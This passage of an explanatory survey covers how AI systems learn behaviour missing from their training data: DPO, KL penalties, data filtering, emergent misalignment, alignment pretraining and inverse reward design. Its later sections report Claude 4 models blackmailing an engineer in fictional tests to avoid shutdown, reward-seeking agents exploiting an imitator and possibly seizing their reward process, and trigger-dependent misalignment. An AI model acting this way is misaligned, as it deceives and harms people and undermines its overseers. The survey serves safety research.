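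RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ in both cases, because it adjusts $\theta$ to increase the average reward over all three routes. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any form, but this policy can't favor the path over the road without also disfavoring the roof. A large language model has far more parameters, but still far fewer than the possible combinations of prompts and answers.

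Gopalan and colleagues propose giving each compared answer an extra adjustable number during training, to account for the part of its reward that the policy can't express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on difficult exam questions. Its accuracy was 25.4 percent before this training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent with the extra numbers. Their theory covers only policies that stay close to the reference model.

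### Unseen answers can also be better

Preference fine-tuning can move probability from the compared answers to a better answer that was never compared. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers, each described by 16 features, with a reward that was a weighted sum of the features. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and RLHF lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers and raised that of the best answer. The compared answers contained enough information about the features for both methods to learn what made an answer good.

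In another simulation, 500 answers shared no features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO again increased the average probability of the unseen answers, but this time the comparisons gave no information about which of those were good. So when the probability of preferred answers falls, the model may be generalizing usefully or drifting randomly, and developers can't tell which from the compared answers alone.

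Developers can make DPO less dependent on such generalization by including better answers in the comparisons. Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, replacing a low-quality preferred answer with the best one raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which answer was rejected.

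Generating new rejected answers with the current model made little difference either. Pan and colleagues prove that when the preferred answers are fixed and the current model generates the rejected ones, DPO is close to imitating the preferred answers with a KL penalty. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on the same benchmark, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation. Good preferred answers therefore matter most, but people or existing models must first be able to write them.

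### What a KL penalty rules out

The KL penalty is infinite for actions the reference never takes, so a drone whose reference was the walker's true policy would never cross the lawn, no matter how much time that saved. But its designers have only a model that learned to imitate the walker from recordings.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. If the imitator gives crossing the lawn a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is reasonable after 1,000 mornings without a crossing, the walker's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. But a drone that crosses the lawn every day has a divergence of just $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the walker is infinite.

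This difference can matter when the reward is flawed. Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes taken, with no term for the playground, and $\lambda = 0.5$ minutes per nat. When the drone chooses between the path and the lawn, crossing saves four minutes, so training multiplies the odds of crossing by $e^{4/0.5} \approx 2{,}981$. The best policy under this objective crosses the playground on three mornings out of four.

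Robot clones often have the opposite problem of being far too certain in situations the recordings don't cover. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. In a new situation, such an imitator hasn't seen enough to rule out actions the person would never take. A system trained to maximize a reward can then search for the actions that earn the most reward among those the imitator hasn't ruled out.

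Limiting a different measure of distance could be worse. *Total variation distance* depends on how much probability a policy moves, not on how unlikely an action was before. Moving 1 percent of the probability to crossing the lawn would count the same whether the walker had crossed it every other day or never. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens even if the reference is the trusted person's exact policy.

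### The proof

The imitator in the main theorem uses *Solomonoff induction*. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the walker's actions. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs are more probable at first, and the imitator updates the weights as it receives recordings.

Now imagine the first morning on which a fence closes the path. For any program that predicts the walker, someone could write a modified version: do what the original does until a fence closes the path, and from then on search for behavior with an expected reward above some target $v$ and follow it. The target can be anything below the best achievable reward. The modification adds at most

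$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward, and $E$ is the event, in this case the fence. The search also needs the number $v\,\xi$, the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, to know when it has found good enough behavior. The constant $d$ covers the search procedure itself.

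Because the modified program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. No recording includes a fence, so the two programs made identical predictions about every recorded morning, and the recordings can't change the ratio between their weights. The same is true of every other program the imitator considers and its modified version. So when the fence appears, programs that now pursue the reward hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

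From that point on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two can't exceed $\Delta$ bits, and neither can its average, the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \leq \Delta \text{ bits}.$$

If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the drone could pursue its flawed reward for as long as it operates, with a total penalty of about 69 nats. Over 10,000 trips, that is 0.007 nats per trip. The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how carefully the walker avoided the playground.

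The number of recordings doesn't appear in the limit either. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that are new to the imitator. After enough years, the recordings will show how the walker deals with fences and snow. But simple new events never run out, since even reaching step one trillion is new when it happens and takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. A policy also incurs no KL penalty while it behaves exactly like the imitator, so it can keep doing that until such an event occurs.

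The theorem shows that there is a reward-seeking policy that incurs only a small penalty, but not that training would find it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the number of bits in $\Delta$ is hard to estimate for a real system. The result is also alarming only if a policy that earns nearly maximal reward behaves badly. Cohen and colleagues mainly worry about a very capable system that could get the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

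### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier rated each finished student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher's lines. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

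The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty was too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget that it couldn't exceed over the whole conversation, and trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it collected much less reward than the others.

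With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated its empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could fit many of them into 256 tokens, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The agent used most of its nats at the beginning. After a few silent turns, Mixtral already assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent could carry out only part of this strategy, but it used nearly all of them moving toward it.

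Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts from the different teachers. It rated the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent, so more room for optimization made the teacher worse.

The reference model would follow a strategy 10 nats away from it in roughly one of every $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was farther from real people than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. However, they didn't count such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

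Doubling the length of the conversations without increasing the total KL budget halved the average allowance per token. Even so, empty replies made up about the same share of the teacher's turns with a budget of 10 nats and a larger share with 20. Once the agent has used the budget needed to start the silence, a longer conversation mostly adds more silence. A small KL divergence per token is therefore weak evidence of safety in a long conversation.

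The experiment used one language model, one artificial reward and an automated judge. It supports the idea that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show, while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. It doesn't test the theorem's further premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple to describe whatever reward it earns. Cohen and colleagues suggest using as the reference an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they had no practical way to build one for a language model.

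## Language models trained on text with a behavior left out

Preference fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already learned to predict more text than anyone has read. This makes it hard to say what the text lacks, and harder to say what effect a gap has. Researchers can study that effect through *data filtering*, in which they remove one kind of content, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything. The filtered model may be unable to do what the removed text described, or it may refuse to. It may also lack only the relevant facts, and do it once someone supplies them.

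### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9 percent in a shorter final stage.

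The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and they did worse than an unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't drop.

The gap also persisted through later training, which matters for models that anyone can download and modify. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the material they had missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for longer. They suspect that good training data would be harder to get than the extra training time, since the harmless dataset and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

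But the models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. In a test with 1,000 questions based on biology papers, the filtered models did well if the prompt included the paper's abstract, so filtering had removed knowledge without making them refuse to answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's internal processing of harmful topics, made the models fail even with the abstract in the prompt. No combination of defenses worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text.

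### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering gave a different result when it targeted a manner of speaking. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

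| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every treatment work better. Above 10 percent toxic text, steering became less effective again, though the steered models were still less toxic than those trained on clean text alone.

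*Steering* means finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way as the model writes. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap for a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, a vector of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. In a tiny network with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, the overlap of rare patterns fell as they became more common in the training data. A model that has read more toxic text may therefore have a cleaner direction to push against.

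Strong steering also made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the score of 2.6 overstates how well the method works. It is fairer to compare weak steering of that model with strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan-trained model was still less toxic, and its predictions suffered less. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning was under two points.

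### Clean text or explained refusals

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared training on clean text with training on text that shows how to handle harmful material. They scored web text for risk from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. One mixture contained only text that scored 0. Another added riskier text that a language model had rewritten with context and warnings. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For the most harmful text, they generated dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

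All the models then had the same safety training, after which almost no harmful requests succeeded. To test whether this effect would last, Maini and colleagues trained the models a little more on school math problems. Such training tends to weaken safety even though the problems are unrelated to it.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the math training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
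| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text was the easiest to misuse. Maini and colleagues think it had never learned to recognize what it should decline. That may be right, but the safest text is also a narrower selection that leaves out many facts, which could also explain the result. The later mixtures build on each other, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the moral lessons.

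Labeling the harmful text helped further. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages during pretraining and had the model avoid continuations likely to produce that marker. The success rate fell to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when the marker was introduced only in later fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results fit with their own because some behaviors depend on specific knowledge and others don't. Answering a question about a virus takes precise facts found in a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't answer. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no special facts, so a model can do either with ordinary words even if it has read no examples. Leaving content out therefore tends to make a model incapable, and only of behavior that depends on knowledge. To learn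 to decline something, a model seems to need examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and the three studies differ in model size and in how they measured success.

### A refusal built on ignorance

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either dropped whole documents or blanked out only the medical words and phrases. With the words and phrases blanked out, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model's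 answer to a health question described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on blanked-out text refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. This suggests that a model doesn't have to know a subject to learn to decline it, though the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

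Their explanation is that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is much easier than telling toxic remarks from harmless ones, since the model knows the words in both. It is also a crude distinction. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers couldn't easily have them refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. And if later training taught such a model medicine, the words would become familiar and the refusals might stop.

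The result narrows the claim about prohibitions, because a model can learn to decline questions on a subject it knows nothing about, provided that the refusal training includes such questions and the boundary is easy to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

Filtering doesn't always leave a model incapable of the omitted behavior either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained without any unsafe pictures still made them. When the training data was filtered photographs from the web, 23.1 percent of the output was unsafe. Presumably a generator can combine elements of several safe pictures into an unsafe one. Further training on a collection of safe images raised the unsafe rate for every model tested.

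### When nobody has been in the situation

Some behavior is missing from human text because no human could have shown it. Nobody has ever been switched off and replaced by a newer version, or copied a thousand times. People have written a good deal about machines in such situations, much of it fiction, but a language model trained on that text has no examples of a person handling them well.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe one view of how models fill this gap. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their view, a language model has to learn how many kinds of people and characters behave in order to predict text, and later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. In a new situation, the model produces what that character would probably do. Each training example is evidence about the character, just as each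 walk past the lawn was evidence about the walker's reward.

Suppose the answers in the training data could come from either a careful programmer or a malicious one, and the malicious one starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The malicious programmer deliberately puts a security flaw in 50 percent of answers, and the careful one does so by mistake in 5 percent. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer by 10. After three flawed answers the odds are about even, and after six the probability of the malicious programmer is 99.9 percent. From then on, the model would also answer questions about medicine or history as a malicious person would. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but Marks and colleagues argue that its effects are similar.

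A language model can learn a behavior from a description, without seeing a demonstration. In one experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Models can also learn behavior from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded that goal. They are unsure how much of a model's behavior their account explains.

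### From insecure code to unrelated harm

The persona view would explain emergent misalignment, which also occurs in reward models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, published by Betley and others in 2025. A model was trained on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, unasked and without warning. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training examples. On the persona view, the insecure code made the model more likely to take on a malicious character, and such a character would do these other things too.

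The new experiments show that the character can depend on small cues. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and about 2 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but when the instructions asked for answers written as Python code, the rates rose to 22 and 31 percent, even with only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture.

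In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

Other remedies had the same weakness. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior after the insecure code made the model look safe on standard questions but not on questions with coding cues. *Inoculation prompting* changes the training examples so that the user asks for the bad behavior. In the calculation above, both programmers would then write the flawed code, so the odds would not change. The method also worked on standard questions, but prompts worded like the inoculation could still trigger the misalignment, even when their meaning was the opposite.

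Several replies dispute how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct the model's behavior almost instantly, but the researchers then noticed that the answers in the two datasets differed in length. Once they evened out the lengths, they could switch the model between bad and good behavior repeatedly. The model's internal activity showed no stable sign of the change.

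*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the misalignment spreads widely but depends more on the task than on the topic. Bad tutoring in one subject carried over to tutoring in others more strongly than bad critiques did. Retraining brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, though Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to retest such models with prompts that resemble the original bad examples.

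A model's earlier learning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity that particular questions produced in a model before narrow training to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. This fits the idea that narrow training draws on something already in the model, but it doesn't show that what it draws on is a character.

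### Stories about machines

If models fill gaps from what they have read about AI, changing what they read should change what they do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a well-behaved and a misbehaving option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

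For each of about two thirds of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for two of the models. No documents matched the remaining questions.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misbehaving option chosen, questions with matching documents | Misbehaving option chosen, other questions |
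|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model had only a weak overall preference for behaving well. Filtering helped even though it targeted a tendency rather than a body of knowledge, which goes against a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' distinction. But adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues note that many of the documents they added show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost no text about an AI in such a situation.

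The difference lasted through later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misbehaving option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of misbehavior also misbehaved less than the ordinary one after safety training, as Li and colleagues' results with toxic text would suggest. But training on text about good AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

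Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objects to relying on removal, arguing that a model that has never seen an AI act badly will work out reasons to do so by itself once it is smart enough. Models of this size are too weak to test that objection.

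### Good behavior with reasons

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests had the model working on its own with tools such as email. They believe the model treated the test prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. It misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

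To demonstrate the missing behavior, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations much like the tests. The rate of misbehavior, averaged over blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when they generated the examples with extra instructions so that the answers discussed the ethics of the choice. Those instructions also told the model to be open and to defer to people, so the improvement may not come from the ethical discussion alone.

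Examples from a different kind of situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked even better for their size. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

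In a related 2026 proposal, researchers at Anthropic argue that demonstrations often don't show which general rule they are meant to teach. Ten thousand examples of an AI declining to sabotage a rival fit both "don't sabotage rivals" and "don't undermine the people in charge", but only the second rule applies when people try to shut the AI down. Their method therefore has the model read about the principles and the reasons for them before it sees any demonstrations.

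Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested. After training on imitations of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods.

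## Ways to get evidence about behavior nobody shows

Each learner so far has had to assume something about the behavior missing from its data, but designers can often replace that assumption with evidence. For example, anyone at the office could tell them to keep the drone out of the playground, but only if the designers thought to ask.

### Asking about imagined behavior

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that automatically generates behavior for a person to judge. ReQueST first trains a model to predict what happens after each action, then uses it to produce imaginary episodes, so nobody has to act out the behavior. A person labels every step of an episode as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a group of reward models on the labels.

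ReQueST searches for episodes that the reward models disagree about, that have a very high or very low predicted reward, or that differ from everything the person has already labeled. High predictions are worth checking because a system that maximizes reward will act on them. If a reward model had learned to prefer longer answers, the same kind of search would soon find a 3,000-word answer, and people could give it a low rating before a chatbot learned to write one.

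In one test of ReQueST, the agent started training in a corner near its goal, with a trap in the opposite corner. After training, it had to start near the trap. Two comparison methods, which asked only about behavior the agent had carried out during training, didn't learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. But the test used simulated people who knew the true reward, so it didn't show whether real people could answer the questions.

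In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring simulated 3D arenas while trying to avoid dangers such as a cliff edge. A network learned from their recordings to generate video of what an agent would see after any series of actions. Contractors then spent only ten more hours judging the generated clips, drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad each moment was.

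In the arena with the cliff edge, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. Leaving out the recordings with falls did not significantly change the finished agent's safety, probably because the contractors also gave low ratings to getting close to the edge.

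Randomly generated clips often leave out important behavior. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating an apple. When contractors used simple labels instead of curves, the reward model had just those ten examples of success to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. If one random clip in 1,000 showed a flight through the playground, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of 500 clips showed it. A search for high predicted rewards should find such a flight sooner, because a reward model with no weight for the playground gives a high score to the quick route across the lawn.

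People may also misjudge what they see. ReQueST can make its episodes more realistic or more informative, and the best balance depends on the task. In the test with the trap, it had to generate positions the agent could not have reached during training. In a car-racing game, realistic episodes worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unfamiliar images hard to interpret. Rahtz and colleagues warn that a future system might tamper with its rewards in ways nobody can recognize. The drone's designers face a simpler version of this problem, since someone shown a clip of an empty lawn may approve of flying across it.

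When people judge well, their answers separate prohibition from the other three readings, even for a flight over the roof. But the designers first need a model that can generate such a flight. Recordings of people walking contain no views from above, so the designers would have to collect footage from drones flying safely elsewhere.

### Recordings of failures

Designers can also use recordings of failed attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents a method that infers rewards from successful and failed demonstrations together. On data from simulated and real robots, it learned faster and generalized better than a standard method, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. Failures can be easy to collect, because people produce them while learning a task by trial and error, and some tasks are easier to fail on purpose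 than to complete.

If a courier cuts across the lawn and the designers label the recording a failure, the drone has an example of what to avoid, but the label also covers the harmless stretches before and after the lawn. *UNIQ* (2024) trains a policy to make the states it visits and the actions it takes as different as possible from those in a set of undesirable demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation, argues against treating every step of a failure as equally bad, because failed attempts often contain long stretches of correct behavior. Its method looks for the point where the attempt went wrong.

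The same idea applies to language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reconstructs the reward behind a model trained with RLHF. Earlier methods typically gave every pair of answers equal weight, but this one emphasizes failures, which rules out more rewards that would otherwise fit.

A failure label doesn't include a reason, however. If someone labels a trip along the road a failure because the parcel arrived late, a learner could mistake a slow route for a forbidden one. The data also won't include failed flights over the roof until somebody tries to fly there.

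### Giving the walker a drone

The designers can give the walker the drone's remote control to find out whether the walker was unwilling or unable to fly over the roof. Suppose they ask the walker to send a parcel from the gate to the office, with $\beta$ at 1 per minute and the same travel times as before. A walker with no objection to flying over the roof would choose that route more than 99.9 percent of the time, while one with an objection worth 20 minutes would almost never choose it. A single flight over the roof would therefore favor "no objection" by about 166,000 to 1.

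If the walker keeps the drone on the path instead, that favors an objection by about 2,900 to 1. The learner reached the same ratio earlier by wrongly assuming that a person on foot could fly. The inference is sound this time because the walker can fly the drone off the path.

Having the walker steer a drone by remote control also helps explain why they keep off the lawn. Even after watching them on foot for a thousand mornings, we could hardly tell whether they dislike wet shoes or are thinking of the children. Flying a drone over the grass doesn't wet their shoes. On a day too windy to fly over the roof, a walker who only minded wet shoes would fly the drone across the grass about 98 percent of the time. A single flight along the path therefore favors some other reason, such as the children, by about 55 to 1.

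This works only if the walker can use the new tool. A nervous beginner may keep the drone low because flying it over a roof is difficult, and the designers would again think the walker objects to something they simply can't do.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same in both. They assume that people choose with a known amount of randomness, much like a Boltzmann-rational walker. A single environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping, so an observer can't tell whether a person takes a tree-lined path for the trees or for the office at the end of it. If the office moves, the person's next choice helps to distinguish these explanations.

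*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Designers build a matrix from the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. To pass, a pair of environments with $|S|$ states must have a rank of $2|S| - 1$. The test doesn't use any recordings, so designers who know the probabilities can check whether a pair is worth studying before they collect data.

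Recording a walker in more environments can't reveal their preferences about things they can't influence. A walker who enjoys sunshine takes the same routes as one who doesn't, because no route affects the weather. The same applies to whether children play outside, if the walker can't affect that. This only becomes a problem when the learner can influence something the walker couldn't. If the drone's noise drives the children indoors, the learner can't tell from the recordings whether the walker would mind.

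Designers can learn fastest by choosing the tasks themselves. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward to each task and observe whether it changes the person's choice. For example, the designers could offer the walker time off work for crossing the lawn. If the penalty lies between 0 and 10,000 minutes, each offer can halve the remaining range, and 14 offers narrow it to less than a minute. A walker who only minded wet shoes would accept the first offer, of 5,000 minutes. The method assumes that the walker always picks the better option and that the designers are prepared for the walker to accept an offer.

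Often the learner can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider a robot that proposes a plan for each task it happens to face, while a person demonstrates a better one whenever the plan is clearly bad. If the reward has $d$ unknown weights and the person tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$, the number of bad plans grows no faster than $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$. This holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, but a person must notice each bad plan before the robot carries it out.

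### What the designer had in mind

When people write the reward themselves, the gaps come from situations they didn't consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind.

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in a world of dirt and grass. Later, the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava whatever value its software produces, and may drive into it.

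Inverse reward design starts from how Alice chose her reward. If $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote down and $w$ is a candidate for what she really wants, the probability that she would write $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w \cdot \phi(\xi)]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a route the robot would take in Alice's test world if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the dirt, grass and other features along it. So Alice is more likely to write a reward that leads to good routes in that world.

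The robot then works backwards. A candidate that favors grass would make Alice's reward a poor choice, so the robot lowers its probability. But no route in her test world touches lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula. A candidate that penalizes lava explains Alice's reward exactly as well as one that rewards it. The robot therefore has evidence about grass and can detect that it has none about lava.

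That knowledge has no effect if the robot maximizes the average reward. If it considers every lava weight from −10 to 10 equally likely, the average is zero, so it takes any shortcut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Because the weight could be −10, it goes around the lava.

To judge a route by its worst case, the robot also needs a baseline to compare it with. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average features of routes in Alice's test world gave better results. This baseline leads the robot to look for something similar to what she approved.

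In simple grid worlds, this robot avoided the lava far better than a literal one. It also did well when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labeled each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Inverse reward design requires a record of the situations the designer considered, which is easy to keep. The record shows where the designer's reward stops being evidence, though it doesn't distinguish among the four readings. If the drone's designers tested their reward only on ground routes, the method would treat a weight of zero for height as unknown, and worst-case planning would keep the drone off the roof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect asking the designer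 follow-up questions to be the key to solving this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method to do so.

### An imitator that asks for help

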